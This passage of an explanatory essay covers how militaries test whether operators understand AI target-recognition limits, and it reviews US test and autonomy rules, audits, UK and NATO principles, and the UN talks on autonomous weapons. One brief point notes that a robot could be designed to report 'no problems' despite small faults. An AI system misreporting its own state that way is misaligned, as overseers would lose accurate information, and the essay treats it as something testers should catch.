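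Both sides have a point, because delay does far more harm against some targets than others. Operators have only seconds to respond to an incoming drone, but a building will still be there tomorrow, so spending another day checking the school in Minab would probably have done the campaign little harm. Speed is also less valuable than it appears if it brings more errors. Suppose one force attacks 100 targets an hour, of which 60 are real, while a slower force attacks 50, of which 45 are real. The faster force destroys 15 more real targets an hour, but it also hits 40 wrong ones instead of five. It may still be ahead if those are decoys and it has only wasted munitions, but if they are homes, it has killed civilians for a fairly small military gain.

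## How can a force test whether operators understand a system's limits?

Arguments about how fast to fight depend heavily on how many of a machine's errors its operators catch. A force can measure this before a war by giving operators cases to which the testers know the right answers and recording how they respond to the machine's advice. Asking operators how much they trust the machine is easier but much less informative.

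### Why a trust questionnaire is not enough

In the study by Conlon and colleagues, the robot's confidence reports changed participants' reliance on it much more than their stated trust, so a questionnaire alone would have missed most of the effect. In a related online study, *‘I’m Confident This Will End Poorly’*, a robot's self-assessment helped operators understand when the task and conditions made it appropriate to rely on the robot. A single trust rating can't measure that understanding, because the right amount of reliance changes from one task to the next.

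Trust ratings can also point the wrong way, as they did in the first RoboLeader experiment, where the safest display earned the least trust.

Testers need to observe operators' decisions first, because even an operator who knows exactly how often a recogniser is right may follow it in the wrong cases. Questionnaires are then useful for finding out why someone ignored a recommendation.

### A friend-or-foe example

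Suppose software labels 100 vehicles as friend or enemy and gets 80 right. An operator sees each label and makes the final decision. Because there are only two possible labels, rejecting a wrong one always gives the right answer.

| | No statement of limits | Good statement of limits |
|---|---|---|
| Right labels followed | 72 of 80 | 76 of 80 |
| Wrong labels followed | 12 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Underreliance rate (right labels rejected) | 8/80 = 10% | 4/80 = 5% |
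| Overreliance rate (wrong labels followed) | 12/20 = 60% | 4/20 = 20% |
| Correct decisions by the team | 72 + 8 = 80 | 76 + 16 = 92 |

Without the statement, the operator corrects eight of the software's mistakes but introduces eight new ones, so the team scores 80, the same as the software alone. With the statement, the team scores 92.

The operator follows 84 labels in the first case and 80 in the second. A tester who counted only followed labels would see almost no change.

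Testers also need to know how well the operator does alone. If the operator alone scores 70, the first team does better than the operator, and a report that left out the software's own score could present this as a success. If the operator alone scores 95, both teams do worse, and the unit should switch the software off unless it needs the software's speed.

For any two-way decision like this one,

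team accuracy = a × (1 − u) + (1 − a) × (1 − o)

where *a* is the machine's accuracy, *u* is the underreliance rate and *o* is the overreliance rate. Suppose the supplier improves the software until it is right 99% of the time, and the operator keeps the better pair of rates, 5% and 20%. In 100 cases, the operator now catches 0.8 errors and rejects about five right labels, so the team scores about 95%, which is worse than the software alone. People would probably reject fewer labels from such a good machine, but a force would have to measure that again.

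Overall accuracy also doesn't show which kinds of mistakes a team makes. If the better team's eight mistakes all involve calling a friendly vehicle an enemy, a commander might prefer a team that makes 20 mistakes but only two of that kind. Testers should report these mistakes separately from the others.

### Predicting the machine's next error

An operator who rarely accepts the software's wrong labels may understand its limits, or may just be good at recognising vehicles. To tell these apart, testers can show the operator each image before the software labels it and ask whether the software will label it correctly.

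The share of correct predictions is a poor measure, because an operator who always predicts success would score 80% in the example. Two better measures are the share of failures the operator foresaw and the share of successes the operator wrongly doubted. An operator who predicts 25 failures, including 15 of the 20 real ones, has foreseen 75% of the failures and wrongly doubted 10 of the 80 successes, or 12.5%.

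Operators' predictions also help locate the problem. If operators predict the errors but follow the labels anyway, they may lack time, a second sensor or permission to disagree, and a clearer display won't fix any of those. If they can't predict the errors, the problem is more likely to be the display, the training or the machine's self-assessment.

### Metrics for the whole exchange

*Metrics for Robot Proficiency Self-assessment and Communication of Proficiency in Human-robot Teams* (Norton, Admoni and colleagues, 2022) collects several dozen metrics and arranges them in four stages. In its running example, a robot fetches bins of bolts and screws for a person building gearboxes. The robot estimates that it will probably drop a bin and tells the person, who doesn't understand why and asks. The robot recognises from the question that its message wasn't enough and explains further. The table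 gives one metric for each stage.

| Stage | Example metric | What the tester measures |
|---|---|---|
| Robot self-assessment | Accuracy against rejection | Accuracy on the tasks the robot accepts, as it declines more of them |
| Communication | Comprehensiveness | Kinds of information in the message, divided by the kinds the robot can convey |
| Human understanding | Expectations | Whether the person correctly predicts what will happen next |
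| Robot's perception of the human | Corrections | How often the person undoes or redoes the robot's work |

The first metric shows whether the machine declines the right tasks. Suppose the recogniser in the friend-or-foe example declines the 20 vehicles it is least sure of, and would have been wrong on 12 of them. It then gets 72 of the other 80 right, so its accuracy rises from 80% to 90%. Declining 20 at random would have left its accuracy at about 80%. A low expected calibration error doesn't guarantee this improvement.

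Comprehensiveness covers details such as probabilities, causes in the surroundings and alternative plans. A high score isn't always good, since extra detail cancelled the benefit of RoboLeader's explanations. Norton and colleagues therefore also measure clutter. They also list truthfulness as a characteristic of a message, because a designer could make a robot report "no problems" when it has small faults that are unlikely to matter. This might avoid distracting the operator, but testers should check for it because the operator can't.

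Testers can measure operators' expectations by pausing a simulation and asking what they think will happen next. In one study that Norton and colleagues describe, participants operated several simulated drones, and researchers paused the simulation twice to ask which way the drones would go next. A related metric, projection clarity, measures how easily and confidently people make such predictions, even if they are wrong, so the Air Force's overconfident target recogniser could have scored very well on it.

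Testers who count an operator's corrections have to separate those that fixed an error from those that caused one. Norton and colleagues treat a high count as a sign that the robot's behaviour doesn't match what the human wants. But in the friend-or-foe example, the operator rejects 16 labels without the statement of limits and 20 with it, and the team performs better with it.

Norton and colleagues present their list as a starting point. Researchers have not yet thoroughly validated some of the metrics, and they don't yet know how a result at one stage affects the next. A force that buys a drone with better self-assessment can't assume that its operators will understand it better, so it has to measure team accuracy as well.

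### What the Pentagon's test manual requires

The main American rules on this kind of testing are in Manual 5000.101, which the US Department of Defense issued in December 2024 (DoD, 2024). It covers operational testing, which checks whether a system works in realistic conditions, and live-fire testing, which examines how well it survives attack and how lethal it is.

Operational testers must collect data on how people and the system work together. Several of the items come close to the subject of limits:

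- how well users can predict and interpret the system's actions, including when it leaves the conditions it was built for
- whether users can recognise unexpected behaviour and react in time to prevent harm to the mission
- whether the instructions and resources that users receive are good enough
- whether there is "confidence between the user and the DoD system"

The first two items come very close to testing whether operators know the competence boundary and can act on that knowledge. The last item is weaker because confidence is desirable only when the system warrants it. A Patriot crew in 2003, for example, would probably have passed that item easily.

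The manual has good provisions on data. Testers must keep an independent set of test cases that the developers never see, including examples unlike the training data. For the desert drone, that would mean snow. Every test strategy must include a "model card", a short document describing the model's capabilities and limits, and a plan for evaluating human-machine teaming. After the system enters service, testers must also evaluate changes in effectiveness caused by updates or gradual drift in the data. Autonomous weapons must also meet the separate requirements of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09.

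But a programme could comply with all this and still not know whether its operators rely on the system appropriately. The manual sets no maximum rate of overreliance or underreliance. It also doesn't call for comparing operators who use the system with operators who work alone, or with operators who use the system without its statement of limits. More detailed advice would normally appear in the guidebooks, since manuals cover what programmes should do and guidebooks cover how to do it, according to slides from CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon information centre. However, programmes can generally ignore guidance because it isn't binding.

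The manual also excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) until test procedures for them mature. The exclusion covers language models that draft plans for a staff, even though the manual tells testers to plan for "hallucinations". Leaving out methods that nobody has worked out yet is reasonable, but staffs already use these models.

### Cuts to the test office, and an audit of test policy

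The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, the office that issued the manual, oversees operational testing across the US armed forces and must by law approve the operational test plans of major weapons programmes. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress, reports that in May 2025, five months after the manual appeared, the defense secretary ordered the office to cut its civilian staff and drop any functions that the law did not require. It also reports that in November he ordered the department to reduce test oversight and streamline test requirements so that weapons would reach units sooner.

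The cuts leave fewer people outside the Army, Navy and Air Force who can question a test plan, although those services can still run trials through their own test organisations. The same office also has to write the missing procedures for generative AI and decide on exceptions to the manual for the programmes it oversees, which is harder with fewer staff.

Slow delivery is a serious argument for reducing the burden of testing. GAO found in June 2025 that 79 major programmes expected to take about 12 years on average to deliver a first capability, by which time an AI model would be badly out of date. But GAO's remedy is to involve testers earlier and test repeatedly during development, not to test less. GAO sent its draft to the Pentagon before the November order, so it did not assess the order's effects.

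GAO compared the Pentagon's test policies with leading companies' practices and found that the policies generally don't require testers to seek user feedback throughout testing. They call for some user feedback in urgent purchases, but not in the two routes that account for most weapons spending. In nearly half of the programmes GAO examined, officials had not consulted testers while drawing up the acquisition strategy. Air Force testers sometimes waited an extra year for a contractor's data and models.

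The Pentagon accepted seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly accepted five and rejected one. The rejected recommendation was that the Navy require agreements setting out how users would give feedback during testing. The Navy replied that, under its policy, programmes already work with fleet operators to choose the tasks and conditions for a test. GAO answered that this isn't the same as getting operators' views throughout.

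User feedback is useful because it comes while developers can still move or reword a warning. Hawley wanted developers to test with real operators at this stage. But feedback doesn't test whether operators understand the system's limits, since they may like a display that misleads them.

### What a sound test would look like

For the desert drone, the testers could put real vehicles in sand and in snowy forest, film them from the air and run the software on the footage. They would know what was under each tree, so they could identify the errors the software actually made. This is much better than changing correct labels at random. Random errors follow no pattern, so no statement of limits could help operators find them, and a good display would look useless. If errors occurred only in snow, the same display would look perfect.

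The force should test people who do the job, with the training they would have in service and as much time per image as they would get in combat. It should randomly assign half of them to see the statement of limits and have the other half use the same software without the statement. Everyone should also judge some images without the software, to measure how well people do alone.

Testing one operator is not enough to measure overreliance reliably. If that operator follows 4 of 20 wrong labels, the measured rate is 20%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 8% to 42%. Testing 20 operators in each group, with 20 wrong labels each, would give 400 decisions per group and a much more precise estimate.

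Choosing the failure rate is harder. If the software fails once in 100 images, each operator would need to review about 2,000 images to see 20 failures. Planting failures more often would shorten the test, but operators who see an error every few minutes stay more alert than they would when errors are rare, so the test would make them look too careful. One solution is to test different groups at two known rates, such as 1 in 5 and 1 in 20. If overreliance is much higher at the lower rate, the force should expect it to be higher still in service, where failures are rarer.

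Some test runs should give operators an incorrect statement of the system's limits, since participants in Conlon and colleagues' research tended to follow even inaccurate reports. Other runs should include an opponent. Manual 5000.101 requires live-fire testers to try to deceive the AI, and they could do this while operators are using it, for example by placing decoys in conditions where the display shows high confidence.

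After each update, the testers can first run the old and new versions on the same images, which requires no operators. If the new version fails only where the old one did, a brief check may be enough. If it fails on images that the old one got right, the testers need to retest operators on those images before the unit relies on the update. If updates arrive every four weeks and a retest takes three, the unit gets only one week with each tested version before the next update replaces it. A force in that position should accept fewer updates and keep using the tested version until the next one has passed.

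## What do military rules and international law require?

Manual 5000.101 covers how testers should examine a system, but not what its designers must show the operator. The main public rule on this for American weapons is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. It applies to autonomous weapons and to semi-autonomous ones, which keep a human in the loop.

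### What Directive 3000.09 asks of designers

The directive's basic requirement is that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't define "appropriate". According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level depends on where and how a force uses the weapon. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out that the 2012 version neither banned autonomous weapons nor required a human in the loop. The 2023 version does neither. In principle, an operator could meet the standard by choosing when and where to launch a weapon that then picks its own targets.

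The directive is more specific about the operator's interface and training. The table lists the directive's requirements alongside accidents described earlier, all of which happened before the first version.

| What the directive requires | A case where it would have mattered |
|---|---|
| An interface that trained operators readily understand, for example because it shows what they must do and what the system will do | F/A-18: the director meant only to prepare a launcher, and it fired by itself |
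| Transparent feedback on system status | *Royal Majesty*: the officers missed the receiver's change to dead reckoning |
| Clear procedures to activate and deactivate functions | Patriot: the batteries stayed in automatic mode while their launchers were on standby |
| Training in the limits of the system's autonomy, including under enemy action | Tornado: the Patriot crew's training had included little on false alarms |

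The directive's requirement that a weapon stop or seek human input covers limits on area and environment as well as time. A commander could therefore rule out using the weapon in snow, but the weapon would still have to detect the snow.

### Limits belong to training, not to the screen

The directive does not require a weapon to show its operator how uncertain its outputs are. It requires feedback on "system status", and its glossary uses "status" only to explain an "operating state", so the most natural reading is that the operator should know what mode the system is in. If an armed version of the desert drone flew over the snowy forest, its screen could read "Searching. Target recognition on" and arguably satisfy the clause, even if the software was right 30% of the time.

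The directive's training clauses do address limits, requiring the armed services to make sure that operators and commanders understand a system's "functioning, capabilities, and limitations" in realistic conditions. A course can teach a crew that snow causes errors, but not whether a particular morning's light snow is enough to cause them. The directive also doesn't require operators to pass a test of this understanding.

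A rule like this could reasonably leave out uncertainty displays, because it covers everything from guided missiles to armed boats, and a compulsory confidence figure would do harm if it came from software like the Air Force's overconfident recogniser. A narrower duty to show the accuracy measured in the test conditions closest to the present ones, or the word "untested" if there were none, would avoid that problem.

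A more serious gap is that the directive excludes unarmed vehicles and any system that isn't a weapon. It therefore doesn't cover the reconnaissance drone, although a strike may depend on what the drone's operator believes. It probably doesn't cover a language model that drafts plans for a staff either. Just Security finds it unclear where AI agents that propose courses of action belong. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software which combines sensor data and selects targets is part of the weapon, and that the rules should treat it that way. If the Pentagon agreed, the interface requirements would apply to many more of the screens that officers use to choose targets.

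Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before development and again before use. Before a weapon enters service, the officials must verify that its interface meets the requirements in the table and that someone will monitor changes in its surroundings, data and use. The weapon needs new approval if its algorithms, targets or intended environment change substantially. For example, if the officials considered the difference substantial, a weapon approved for the desert would need new approval for a snowy forest.

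Supervised defences against sudden or mass attacks are exempt from this review, and a Patriot battery in automatic mode would probably qualify when defending a base against missiles. The deputy defence secretary can also waive the review in cases of "urgent military need". In both cases the interface requirements still apply, but the three officials don't check whether the weapon meets them. The waiver is understandable in wartime, but a force is also most likely then to take a weapon somewhere nobody has tested it.

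### NSPM-11 and the overdue update

President Trump ordered a new version of the directive on 5 June 2026, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days, which ended on 3 September, and called for a review every year after that.

The memorandum calls on national security agencies to adopt AI faster by removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". It also calls for systems that are reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines robustness as maintaining performance in varied circumstances, including outside the intended conditions. Requiring robustness makes sense for a drone flying over snow, but it doesn't help the operator of a drone that lacks it. The definition of controllability is more relevant to communicating limits because it includes the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes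 and take corrective action, and operators can only correct errors they can see.

Two other provisions could help operators. One orders a general curriculum on the capabilities and limitations of current AI. The other says that no company should be able to materially modify a system that forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. The White House presents this as a way to protect the supply of AI. It would also stop suppliers from releasing an update before anyone had warned crews that it changed where the software makes errors.

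Senator Ruben Gallego objected a week later in a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth (Office of Senator Gallego, 2026). He argued that an update that significantly weakened the safeguards would risk friendly fire and civilian harm, and he doubted that 90 days was enough time to analyse those risks. He also argued that an enemy would have a reason to cause a bad accident by deceiving a weapon the Pentagon had fielded in haste, because a country that hosts American forces might then close its bases or airspace.

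Gallego wrote the letter before there was an update, so it is a warning, not evidence that the Pentagon had cut anything. His point about deception is still convincing, because an enemy can choose inputs that the software scores highly but gets wrong. One of his six questions covered targeting recommendations from decision aids, which the directive largely leaves out, but none covered what operators would see on their screens.

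The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December 2026, three months after the deadline. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) reported in late September that the Pentagon had not released one. The 2023 text therefore remains the latest public version, and the update's changes are unknown.

An unpublished revision is possible, because the Pentagon has already revised a related document without announcing it. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story, reports on that document, a targeting doctrine the military approved in April. The doctrine describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", whereas a human initiates them now. That would move operators from in the loop to on the loop. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational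 decisions. That can be true of current operations without contradicting the doctrine.

Meanwhile, the Pentagon is building an organisation to use these weapons. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a new command for uncrewed systems should reach its first operational stage by 1 October 2027. The memo also set a deadline of 4 December 2026 for directing the services on career fields in robotics. These career fields could help operators if they keep people in one job long enough to learn a system, which the Army often failed to do with Patriot crews.

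Congress could also write rules that the Pentagon could not waive or revise on its own. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports a step towards that.

### What the October 2026 audit found

Directive 3000.09 also requires AI in weapons to be consistent with the Pentagon's Responsible AI strategy. In April, 29 of the strategy's 64 planned efforts were still incomplete, according to Military Times's account of a Government Accountability Office report dated 14 October 2026. The office in charge had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February, and its officials doubted they would fill the rest during a reorganisation. A council meant to coordinate the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025.

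The auditors also surveyed officials from ten AI projects, including tools that identify targets. Three said they "don't know" whether anyone will continuously monitor their system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Four said their project's requirements didn't align with the Pentagon's six responsible-AI tenets. Six had identified risks in using their system in operations, which may be a good sign, because a team that has found no risks may not have looked.

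These answers come from ten of more than 300 projects, and some of the ten were at an early stage, so "don't know" may only mean that nobody had decided yet. But a force needs monitoring to learn that its software has crossed a competence boundary. Without it, the first sign of trouble over the snowy forest would be an operator's suspicion or a strike on the wrong vehicle.

The tenets, from a 2021 memo, encourage monitoring. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, said that people working on AI at the Pentagon considered them important but that they weren't rules. Monitoring may therefore be only advisory for a tool that suggests targets to an officer, though it is compulsory for an autonomous weapon that needs senior approval. The Pentagon accepted the auditors' two recommendations, to address the staffing shortage and to give the council a formal charter.

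### How Britain and NATO handle understanding

Britain's equivalent rules are in Joint Service Publication 936, on dependable AI in defence. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional-development site, compares them with other countries' positions and summarises the British standard as "appropriate human oversight", which is about as vague as the American phrase.

The principles behind the British rules are stronger on the operator's understanding. The Ministry of Defence set them out in its 2022 policy *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*. One principle is that the relevant people must appropriately understand AI systems and their outputs, and that designers must build in the means for them to do so, rather than leaving it to training alone. An analyst who doesn't know how likely a particular detection is to be wrong hasn't understood that output. The policy applies to defence AI in general,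 so it would cover the reconnaissance drone and the staff's language model.

NATO's 2021 principles, revised in 2024, commit members to "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and to AI that people can appropriately understand. These commitments are much too general for a designer to build from. Of the three documents, the American directive gives the most usable instructions about controls and modes, and the British policy comes closest to requiring a system to communicate its limits. None of them explicitly requires a display of uncertainty.

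### Why the law cares about foreseeable effects

International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, applies to every weapon, including those that use AI. Many of its rules on attacks are in a 1977 treaty, the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not ratified the treaty but accepts its core rules as binding. Attackers must distinguish military targets from civilians and take feasible precautions. They must not attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage they anticipate.

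The word "expected" matters because a commander can't judge the expected harm without knowing how the weapon will behave. Suppose a commander approves strikes on ten vehicles that software has labelled as tanks, on a road that civilians also use. If the software is right 90% of the time, the commander should expect one wrong strike. If it is right 30% of the time in that day's weather, the commander should expect seven. The first attack might be lawful and the second almost certainly wouldn't be, even though the commander would see the same ten labels in both.

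The 1977 treaty also requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian when in doubt. A screen that hides the system's uncertainty makes that rule harder to follow.

The law generally judges commanders on the information reasonably available to them at the time. If an overconfident display misled the commander, the seven wrong strikes might break no rule that a court could enforce against that officer. This is a good reason to put duties on the people who design and test the system. The same standard could also lead an army worried about liability to prefer a vaguer screen, because an officer who fires after reading "about 3 in 10 identifications right" is much easier to blame than one who saw only a label. Leaving the choice of display to each programme is therefore risky.

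The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes this body of law, wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people directly, and restricts all others. Since 2021 it has described unpredictable autonomous weapons as those designed or used in such a way that people can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain their effects. It repeated its call for a ban in November 2026, according to Anews.

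Under that description, a weapon can be acceptable in one place and banned in another. An armed desert drone might be acceptable over sand, where its makers have tested it, but not over snow. Predictability is different from accuracy. A weapon that is reliably right about its targets 60% of the time has predictable results on average, although nobody can say which targets it will get wrong. All weapons are somewhat unpredictable, so a ban would depend on what counts as "sufficiently", and states would probably disagree about that.

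### The text that experts agreed in Geneva

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that bans or restricts weapons considered indiscriminate or excessively harmful. Its members decide by consensus, so a single state can block a decision. In 2023 they asked a group of government experts to draft elements of a possible agreement.

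The CCW GGE on LAWS's draft *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025) would require states to ensure that people understand a weapon's capabilities and limitations and its anticipated effects in different circumstances. States would do this through testing, including realistic simulations, and through guidance, training and instructions for operators and the chain of command. This requirement is close to the training clause in Directive 3000.09, and neither mentions what information the weapon itself should give the operator.

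The experts changed the draft before they adopted their final report on 4 September 2026. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that 128 states joined the consensus. According to IANS, citing The Washington Post, the United States and Russia forced the removal of several safeguards, including a requirement for humans to review targets selected by AI. The words "predictable" and "reliable" and a reference to explainability were also removed. The clause on understanding may have survived, but it would mean less without them, because a state could train its operators thoroughly in the limits of a weapon whose behaviour remained unpredictable.

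Some states also read the remaining text narrowly. In a United Nations transcript, Turkey's delegate says that the text's references to control and human judgement create no standard beyond existing law and don't require constant human control.

### Existing law or a new treaty

The convention's Review Conference considered the experts' report from 16 to 20 November 2026. The conference gave a group of experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, Anews reports. A binding protocol remains possible, but the states did not agree to negotiate one. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement", although the UN secretary-general had wanted a binding treaty concluded by the end of 2026. The Red Cross said states had missed an opportunity.

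The United States and Russia are among the states opposing new binding rules, arguing that existing law is enough, according to a Reuters report in ThePrint. They have a case, because the duties to distinguish civilians from combatants, take precautions and avoid excessive harm apply to every weapon, and a commander who knowingly sends a drone beyond its limits can already break them. States also have no agreed definition of an autonomous weapon, so a treaty might adopt one that the technology soon makes obsolete.

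Supporters of a treaty reply that existing law puts duties on states and individuals but not on machines, so there may be nobody to hold responsible when software makes the mistake. Human Rights Watch (2026) and two other groups add that states should act before these weapons become entrenched in military practice. They blame years of stalemate on a few governments that exploited the consensus rule. According to Stop Killer Robots (2026), a campaign for a treaty, more than 70 states had said by August that they were ready to negotiate from the experts' text.

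Current law seems too indirect about operators' understanding. It holds commanders responsible for foreseeable harm, but leaves states largely free to decide how much to measure in advance and how much of that to tell a drone crew. The December draft would have made some of this explicit.

For the United States, the draft clause on understanding would add little to what Directive 3000.09 already requires. The main difference is that a president can order a directive rewritten in 90 days, while a treaty would also bind the next administration unless it withdrew. Supporters of a treaty want that permanence, but governments that expect AI to keep changing have some reason to resist it. The Pentagon could require weapons to show operators how accurate they were in tests without a treaty, by adding that rule to the directive's overdue update.
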